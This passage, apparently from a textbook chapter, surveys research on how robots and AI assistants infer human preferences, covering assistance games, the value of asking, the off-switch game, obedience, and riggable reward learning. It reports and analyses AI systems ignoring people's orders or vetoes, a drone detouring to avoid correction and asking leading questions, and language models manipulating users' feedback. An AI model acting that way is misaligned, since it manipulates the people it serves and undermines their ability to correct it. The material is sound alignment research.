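|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| hall | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| detour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The carpet and the detour tie, but a robot that may choose at random can do better. If it takes the carpet 60 per cent of the time and the hall 40 per cent, its average regret is at most 1.2 whichever reward function is Ana's. Unlike the worst-case planner in inverse reward design, a rule based on regret doesn't depend on where each reward function has its zero, because adding 5 to all of a quiet Ana's rewards doesn't change her regrets.

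In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a driver passes balls, squares and triangles on a road, and a program estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the program chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback did not show which policy the driver preferred. The program reports how large its error might be, so its user can decide whether to collect more feedback.

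The tested algorithm handles only comparisons between two policies, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. To define that set, the designer still has to assume something about people, such as that a demonstration falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. If the designer allowed every possible planner, every reward function would be feasible, and the robot could again guarantee no better than half the largest regret.

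### People who are still learning what they like

Ana may not know her own preferences yet. If she has just moved in, she may try all three routes before she finds out that wheel marks annoy her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a person does but not the rewards they receive.

They first considered a *no-regret learner*, a person whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can do almost as well as this person by copying their latest choice, but it may never learn how they rank the other options. Someone who takes the hall every day has no regret whether they prefer the hall or like all three routes equally, so the observer can't tell which is true.

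The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making Boltzmann mistakes while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. If p(a) is the share of the time that they have chosen option a, the observer estimates

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − the average of log p over all options)

up to a constant. Suppose Ana tries three kinds of coffee bean and chooses them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the estimates are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. Early experiments distort them at first, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if Ana learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option often enough. The observer has to know β, and the result doesn't cover people whose mistakes follow another pattern.

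Changes in someone's behaviour can also be evidence of what they want. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), a simulated person chooses between two buttons that each give an apple or a banana at random. If the person knows that the buttons are equivalent, their choice doesn't show which fruit they prefer. But while they are still learning what the buttons do, they tend to press the same one again after getting the fruit they like, which reveals their preference.

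Giles and Chan then tested four reward functions that they had shaped so that an experienced person would behave identically under all of them. No amount of watching such a person could show the program which function was the true one. When the program instead watched a learner with β = 5, and knew exactly how that simulated person learned, its probability for the true function rose to nearly 1 within 500 attempts. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, a program that wrongly treated the learner as experienced ended with a probability for the true function only slightly above its initial 4 per cent. Giles and Chan found that a program that allowed for learning usually did well even when it had some details of the learning process wrong. They see a reason for designers who can't model the learning to let people practise before recording them.

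In both papers, the learner receives the true reward and gradually learns to predict it. Another proposal is that people treat the pleasure or disgust they feel as evidence about their values, and weigh it like any other evidence. Suppose Ana sips a new coffee and winces. Before tasting it, she thought it equally likely that she would come to value it or not. If she would wince with probability 0.1 at a coffee she will come to value and 0.7 at one she won't, the probability that she will value this one falls to 0.125. But if she has just brushed her teeth, the toothpaste might make her likely to wince either way, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, and then it falls only to 0.46. Facts can change her estimate too. If she learns that coffee is spoiling her sleep, she may value it less without any new sensation.

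On this view, when Ana tells the robot what she wants, she is giving her current best guess. If she says she loves dark roast but leaves half of every cup, the robot may have reason to doubt the guess, though she may just be in a hurry.

The proposal assumes that Ana's values exist for her to discover, but they may not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human preferences as partly indeterminate and constantly drifting with experience. If Ana's preferences drift, the robot has to give less weight to old evidence, which limits how much evidence it can accumulate. For example, if a day's evidence loses half its weight every 30 days, the total never exceeds about 44 days' worth of fresh evidence, even after ten years with her.

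## Deciding when to act, ask or obey

Ana's robot has to deliver the coffee before it can be certain what she wants. It can take the route that looks best so far, ask her, or do as she says even when it calculates that something else would be better. The right choice depends on what it could still learn and how much trouble a question or a mistake would cause her.

### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. It consists of:

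- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of the next state s′ when the person takes action aᴴ and the robot takes action aᴿ in state s
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive, where θ stands for the person's goal
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities of states and goals, which both players know
- the discount factor γ

The person sees θ at the start, but the robot never sees it. Both see the state and each other's actions. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward.

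The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both have reason to because they share a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to work as if alone would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each gives a higher total reward whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

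So a person who knows that a robot is learning from her should not simply demonstrate the best behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation on a grid map. An ordinary expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other valuable areas, and the robot then did better on its own. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. If it expected a perfect one, many reward functions predicted the same route, so the demonstration could not show the robot which of them was right.

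The best pair of policies also shows only what Ana and her robot could achieve if they had agreed on their policies beforehand, which they haven't.

### One block that settles the goal

If people choose their actions to teach the robot what they want, it can interpret those actions as teaching. It considers why Ana chose this action when she knew it was watching, and what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Computing this for a whole game is usually far too slow, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which it takes a single step.

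In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, starting from a stack of two. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person places a block at the side.

A standard inverse reinforcement learner assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, the side is her only good move. If she wants the tall one, both moves are equally good, so she picks the side half the time. With a prior b on the wide shape, the posterior is

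b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because it assumes that she never makes a mistake. If b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below 1/2 and the robot puts its block on top. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way the robot completes the tall shape, so she has no move that would get her the wide one.

A robot that reads her move as teaching exceeds the ceiling. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have put her block on top, which would have ruled out the wide shape. She didn't, so the robot concludes that she must want the wide one, and its posterior for that shape goes to 1 whatever the prior was.

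Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies under two conditions. Both concern the person's best actions for each goal, allowing for how a standard learner would respond to them. The first condition is that no action is among the best for two different goals. The second is that after any of these actions, the team can still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal all along.

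Ana's own walks to the kitchen fail the second condition. The carpet is the best route whether she is fast or quiet, so she would have to take a worse route to show the robot which she is.

The result also requires the person to choose almost perfectly. Suppose b = 0.2 and the standard learner she imagines has a β of 1. By Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, the side block raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.31 if her own β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. She must also imagine that the standard learner sometimes places the wrong block. If it never did, both moves would be equally safe for someone who wanted the tall shape, and the side block would be ambiguous again.

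### When the person isn't teaching

The robot may also wrongly think that she is teaching. With b = 0.2 and players who make no mistakes, these are the average rewards for each combination in the block game.

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The score is low because someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot puts her block at the side half the time. The robot is then certain that she wants the wide shape, and spoils the tall one.

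This is an example of the result mentioned earlier, that it is safer to treat people as ordinary reward-seekers than as teachers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person or robot *literal* if they ignore teaching and *pedagogic* if they allow for it. They prove in three steps that treating a pedagogic person as literal is never the worse mistake:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with the same person.
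2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. Half the people were paid only for their own moves, and the other half were also paid for what a learner would earn after watching them. The pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70 per cent of those people better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, so the mixture explains only part of its poor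 performance. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better did not help.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot which reads actions as teaching gives people more control, regardless of how accurate its model of them is. In the block game, this is true for someone who knows how the robot will read her move. The literal robot is the safer default for a new user, who doesn't know this. It would be simpler for Ana to tell the robot in words what she wants.

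### Helping with a house in Minecraft

Most research on assistance games has used tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house. The assistant can't see the person's plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players earn 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

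A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. The model of the person combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

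With a simulated builder, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

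Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A shared reward gives it no reason to do this. They suggest training language models in the same kind of game, with one model playing a user whose task is hidden from the assistant. The assistant would then gain by asking about the task.

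### What a question is worth

A question is useful if the answer could change what the robot does. Its value is

Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Before it has any evidence, the robot's best route is the carpet, with an expected reward of 2.00. If Ana truthfully says what she wants, the robot can earn 3 if she is fast, 2 if she is careful and 3 if she is quiet, or 2.67 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.67, and the robot should ask only if the interruption costs her less than that.

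After Ana redirects the robot to the hall, the hall has an expected reward of 1.91. A truthful answer to the same question would now raise the expected reward to 2.30, a gain of only 0.39. If the interruption reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot should ask before the correction but not after it.

The choice of question matters as well. This table compares four questions the robot could ask before it has any evidence.

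| Question | Information in the answer | Expected reward afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What matters to you?" | 1.58 bits | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| "Do you mind wheel marks?" | 0.92 bits | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| "Do you want quiet near the child?" | 0.92 bits | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| "Is speed all that matters?" | 0.92 bits | 2.00 | 0 |

The three yes-or-no questions are equally informative, but the last is useless because the carpet remains the best choice whatever she answers. The question about wheel marks is as useful as the open one. It doesn't reveal whether she wants speed or quiet, but the carpet is the best choice for both.

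A robot that only tries to reduce its uncertainty ignores these differences. For example, the robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question whenever the entropy of its beliefs exceeds a scaled penalty for interrupting, and it picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. If every route but the detour were blocked, Ana's robot would still have 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so under this rule it might still ask, even though it could only take the detour.

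A question is less valuable when the answer may be wrong. If Ana gives the wrong answer about wheel marks one time in ten, the question is worth 0.47 instead of 0.67. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) accounts for this in an exploring robot that can call a human operator. Its program estimates how well the robot would do alone and how well it would do with help, which depends partly on the operator's expertise.

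But an answer can be useful more than once. If the robot fetches coffee every day for a month and Ana's wishes don't change, knowing them from the start is worth up to 20 points in total. That would justify a fairly annoying question on the first day.

Sometimes the robot can learn as much by starting the task as by asking. Suppose it heads for the carpet, and Ana, if she is careful, always stops it before it does any damage. The probability that she is careful is 1/3, so she would have to correct the robot only a third of the time, whereas a question would interrupt her every time. Acting first is then better unless a correction bothers her more than three times as much as a question. If she would notice only after the wheels had marked the carpet, the robot should ask.

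### REVOIR: weighing questions in language models

Language-model assistants face the same choice when a request is ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a program called REVOIR that calculates the value of asking at each turn. In the question-answering tests, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five possible intentions behind the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as the posterior.
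2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each intention. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each intention, it imagines the user's reply, updates the scores and works out how good the next answer would be.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value, after subtracting the costs of reading and replying, is higher than the value of answering now.

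If the user can correct a bad answer, REVOIR also imagines those corrections and adds their value to that of answering now.

REVOIR needs a model of the user to predict replies to questions it might ask. The tests also need a simulated user to answer the questions it does ask. For the simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a different language model with different instructions, and gave the true intention only to that model. Otherwise, REVOIR could have predicted the replies unrealistically well.

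One test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. The table shows results for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. "Clarifications" counts both questions and corrections, and the score runs from 0 to 1. For the two methods that take a limit on message length, the results shown are for the highest limit.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Clarifications, user can correct | Score |
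|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Asks until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Maximises information minus costs | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, while the other methods that ask questions needed more clarifications in total. With its strictest message limit, REVOIR's total also rose, from 1.9 to 2.2. The scores of the last two methods are so close that, with this small model, REVOIR's main advantage is bothering the user less when corrections are possible. With two larger models, it was also more accurate than letting the model decide for itself. More reasoning did not reliably make models better at asking. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions when it reasoned at length, apparently because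 its reasoning went into its answer.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by covering several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. When it used some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. A robot delivering one cup of coffee can't cover several interpretations this way, because it can take only one route.

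The second test, ADAPT, is more like Ana's house. An agent cooks in a simulated home for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 56 per cent of a new user's preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied roughly as many preferences as an agent that always asked, using an eleventh of the questions.

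Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users, but they did compare the simulated user's judgments with people's. People who read the conversations agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted but only 8 of the 18 it rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the tests suggest. REVOIR coped well with a simulated user who sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess." It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

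### Helping too early or too late

A robot can also watch what someone is doing and help without receiving a request or asking a question. If Ana takes a plate from the cupboard, she may be setting the table or making herself a sandwich. If the robot waits until she has laid every place, it can no longer help, but if it fetches six forks immediately, it may have to put them back.

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep several guesses about a person's goal and update them after each action. The training needs no record of people's actual goals. A model receives reward when its guesses are plausible in themselves and make the person's actions probable, with a bonus for spreading its confidence over several guesses.

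In a simulated household, a helper using a trained four-billion-parameter model sped up tasks by 19.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent before training. A helper that pursued random goals slowed the person down by 2.2 per cent. The gain fell to 10.3 per cent when the model kept only one guess, and to 5.2 per cent without the bonus for spreading confidence. Both changes make a helper more likely to commit too early, though the researchers did not separately measure how much time early mistakes wasted.

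A helper that constantly changes its guess does no better. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

In household tasks with 12 real people, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4 per cent. Both clearly helped, but the standard errors were above 6 points, so the results don't establish which was better.

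### When to obey

The robot can also announce what it is about to do and let Ana veto it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat this as another way of getting information. Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the person, compared with what happens if she vetoes it, and let π(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot gains

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

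by waiting for her decision instead of choosing for itself. If she never errs, this can't be negative, because she stops only plans that are bad for her.

Suppose the robot announces that it will cross the carpet unless Ana objects, in which case it will use the hall. The carpet is worth 1 more than the hall if she is fast, 2 less if she is careful and 3 more if she is quiet. If she always decides correctly, her veto is worth 0.67, the same as a truthful answer. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it is worth 0.45. Below a β of about 0.3, its value is negative, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

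This argument for disobedience depends on the robot's estimate of how reliable people are. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when this estimate is wrong. In their model, the person gives an order at every step, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks she really wants. They define the *autonomy advantage* as how much more reward the robot expects to earn than one that always obeys.

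With a correct model, this advantage is never negative, and it stays at zero only if the person always gives the best order. If she is less reliable, the advantage eventually becomes larger, but it takes longer to appear because the robot learns less about her goals from each order. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

Suppose Ana has told the robot to use the hall and mentioned that she just cleaned the carpet, so it puts the probability of careful at 0.965. Now she says, "Take the carpet." At β = 1, the order lowers this probability to 0.78. The hall's expected reward is still higher, at 1.92 against 0.65 for the carpet, so the robot disobeys. If Ana misspoke, disobeying her prevents wheel marks she didn't want.

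But suppose someone has just painted the hall, and Ana would rather have marks on the carpet than paint on the wheels. None of the robot's three candidate functions accounts for paint, so it takes her sensible order for a mistake and drives into the wet paint. If its designer had included a fourth candidate, with a prior probability of 0.05 and rewards of 3 for the carpet, −3 for the hall and 1 for the detour, her order would have raised that candidate's probability to 0.29. The expected rewards would then have been 1.34 for the carpet, 1 for the detour and 0.48 for the hall, so the robot would have obeyed.

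Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With irrelevant extra features in its model, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

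Milli and colleagues recommend that the robot act on the reward function with the highest likelihood and ignore the prior. If the weights in the reward function can be any size, a wrong β only rescales them without changing the robot's actions. This robot also obeys the first order it receives whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best one.

This last property provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the experiments, and checks whether it could have justified each one taken alone. If it often couldn't, its model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise. But the test would not detect the wet paint from Ana's one order, because a fast Ana could have given the same order.

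Before disobeying, the robot can ask whether she meant the carpet. A truthful account of what she wants is worth 0.29 if the robot considers only the three candidates, and 1.10 if it also considers the possibility of wet paint. A robot that allows for reasons it has never seen therefore has more to gain from asking. It should avoid leading questions, since they could prompt her to give the answer it expects.

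## When the robot can influence the evidence

A robot learns little about what someone wants by asking a leading question, but a badly built robot may still prefer to ask one. This can happen when the robot scores itself by the goal it infers and its actions affect what it infers. It then scores highest when the evidence points to a goal that is easy to satisfy.

### The drone and the leading question

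The delivery drone doesn't know whether a customer wants a sandwich at home or at the office. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar robot in an essay on the website Arbital. It always pursues the goal that currently looks most likely, which is "home" at 60 per cent. One route there passes the restaurant where the customer is having lunch, and a customer who wanted the delivery at the office would see the robot and say so. If a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and any other delivery 0, passing the restaurant is worth only 0.6 by the robot's current goal, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the customer will send it to the office. A route that avoids the customer is worth 1 by the same goal, so the robot will take a long detour to avoid being corrected.

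Dewey's value learner avoids this mistake because it judges each plan by the probabilities it will have after carrying it out. But its designer still has to choose how an answer changes those probabilities. Suppose the drone believes whatever the customer says. The office (goal u) and home (goal v) are equally likely. Satisfying u is worth 6, because the office is far away, and satisfying v is worth 10. Serving the wrong goal is worth nothing.

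The drone can ask, "Home or office?", which yields the truth. Or it can ask, "I'll bring it to your home, shall I?", which yields "home" 90 per cent of the time. Customers who want the sandwich at home always say so, which means that four in five of those who want it at the office also say "home". A drone that scores itself by the goal it ends up with expects

neutral question: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8

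leading question: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6

so it asks the leading question. A drone that treats the customer's wish as a fixed fact expects

neutral question: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8

leading question: 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.6

The last term covers the customers who wanted the sandwich at the office but agreed to "home". The first drone counts them as satisfied. The second drone would expect 5 from flying to the home without asking, so the neutral question is worth 3 to it and the leading question only 0.6.

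*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing designs like these by asking whether the machine would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains. A button that made every customer answer "home" would raise the first drone's expected score from 8 to 10. The second drone's expected score after pressing it would be only 5, so it would not press the button.

Less drastic methods would also work. Armstrong mentions choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired and using ambiguous words. Language models already do something similar. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that manipulate users into giving feedback that raises the models' reward but doesn't serve the users. The paper calls this *feedback gaming* and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people.

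Ana's robot could have the same incentive. It can earn 3 on the carpet if she doesn't mind wheel marks, but only 2 in the hall if she does. A robot that scores itself by her answer would therefore ask, "You don't mind a few wheel marks, do you?" Now suppose that every reward were 5 higher in the case where Ana minds the marks. Her preferences in that case would be the same, but the hall would be worth 7, so the robot would try to get her to say that she does mind.

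### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Why we want unbiased learning processes* calls a learning process *biased* if the agent's choice of policy changes the final probability it can expect to assign to a reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later called such processes *riggable* and defined two conditions that a good process should meet.

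Let h be the complete history of what the robot does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The average reward function after h is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

with the sum running over the reward functions. The process is *unriggable* if

Σ P(h | past, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Here the sum runs over the complete histories. The robot can expect to learn something, but it can't push the result in a direction it has chosen.

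The first drone violates this condition. Its average probability for "home" is 0.5 after the neutral question and 0.9 after the leading one. The second drone takes into account that the answer "home" to a leading question is right only five times in nine. Its average probability is therefore 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before it asked. Bayesian updating always leaves the average probability unchanged, a property known as *conservation of expected evidence*.

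The process is *uninfluenceable* if a fixed rule P(R | μ) links each possible environment μ to the reward functions, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

with the sum running over the environments. The history then matters only for what it reveals about the environment, which the robot didn't choose. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this to looking at a coin that someone has already tossed, as opposed to turning the coin over.

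Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| they agree, and either answer is equally likely | yes | yes |
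| each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | yes | no |
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | no | no |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent. In the middle case, neither parent is likelier to say "banker", so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". Under the child's rule, the correct career then depends on which parent the child asks. No fact about the parents settles which career is right, so the process is still influenceable.

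When a learning process is riggable, the best policy may wastefully give up reward under every reward function. Suppose that in the last case, asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens when the process is unriggable. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that it does.

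An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process would rule this out, since the swap reveals nothing about the world.

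*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that unriggability is also fragile when a process is influenceable. Suppose the child in the middle case finds the mother's diary and becomes 80 per cent sure that she will say "banker". Asking her is now worth 8.2 and asking the father 5.5, so the child can rig the result by choosing whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed what the child expected from both, and the child would still gain nothing by choosing between them.

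### What the learners did in a grid world

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a grid world in which a robot can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands nearer to the robot than the mother does. The standard robot gives each career a probability of one half until it asks, then accepts the first answer it hears. The other robot's goal is whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, which the researchers count as the correct goal.

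| What the parents will say | What the standard robot does | Score it expects | Its score on the correct goal | Score of the other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| either answer, independently | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
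| either answer, but both the same | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot wastes time asking a question whose answer it can already predict, because its rule counts only answers it has heard. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. The researchers designed these tiny worlds to bring out the faults, so they show that the faults can occur but not how common they would be in practice.

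The second robot illustrates a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write one itself. But an agent told to maximise what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Similarly, Ana's robot could aim at what she would have said if it had asked her plainly at breakfast.

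This is difficult because someone has to define "asking" and "plainly" in advance, and the robot has to predict an answer that Ana may never give. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other benefits.

According to the same article, an uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. A household robot's learning process would be uninfluenceable if it took its orders from an infant who answers at random, or if it found out what its owner wants and did the opposite. Koen Holtman, commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, describes a robot with a fixed reward for making its teacher smile. The robot has no reason to manipulate what it learns, but it would still have a strong incentive to give the teacher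 a drug that causes smiling.

### Do assistance games avoid the problem?

In an assistance game, the robot earns the person's own reward. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the robot can still benefit from a false answer about what the person wants, because the game's model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes is too crude. If the robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate them, it can force them to confirm a reward function that is easy to maximise.

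Christiano replied in the comments that researchers usually assume the person's values are fixed before the robot's first action, in which case the robot can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that believes there is a 40 per cent chance that someone likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't, and the robot expects them to report their preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving it has an expected value of −1 and wouldn't make their answer more informative, so the robot doesn't give it. In reality, someone who has had heroin may well ask for more regardless of what they wanted before, but this robot doesn't foresee that, so it can't plan to exploit it.

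If the drone wrongly believed that its leading question was neutral, it would expect 8 from either question and have no reason to prefer the leading one. If it did ask that one, it would misread the answer. It expects 9.6 only if it predicts the answer with one model, in which customers say "home" 90 per cent of the time, and interprets the answer with another, in which customers always tell the truth. Christiano found it strange that anyone would build an agent with two inconsistent models.

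Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2020 in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. If designers train one part of a system to score well by a fixed rule for estimating preferences, that part can learn to manipulate the estimates. In an assistance game, a single system both estimates preferences and acts on them, and the true reward is fixed by definition, so rigging the estimates can't be the best policy.

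Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour. For the drone, it could be

R = I(home) × R(home) + I(office) × R(office)

where I(home) is 1 if the customer says "home" and 0 otherwise, and I(office) works the same way. This is one unchanging function of the history, yet the way to maximise it is to get the customer to say "home". People can have wishes of this form. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it, which gives a medical robot a reason to talk them into consenting.

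Armstrong's other objection is that people don't fully know their own reward functions. Suppose a robot assumes they do, and learns that people refuse heroin but ask for more after someone has forced it on them. Even if no part of the robot has tricked another, it may conclude that people want heroin on condition that someone forces it on them first.

Shah replied that the claim was only that the best policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's own prior. Shah agreed that a bad prior or updating rule could still lead to bad behaviour, and that treating people as rational would probably be unsafe. Armstrong acknowledged having misunderstood the original point and accepted that there is no rigging when the robot learns about things it cannot influence. Assistance games therefore remove the first drone's incentive to ask its leading question, provided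 that the robot predicts and interprets answers with the same model. They don't supply a correct model of the person, so a robot with a wrong model can still do harm even if it updates its beliefs correctly.

Even a good model would have to deal with people whose tastes change. Armstrong gives the example of someone who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't object if a robot gently argued for trying one, but they would object if it used force, or if it argued for heroin instead. The robot needs some account of that difference, which the rules of the game don't provide.

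### Preferences about how the robot learns

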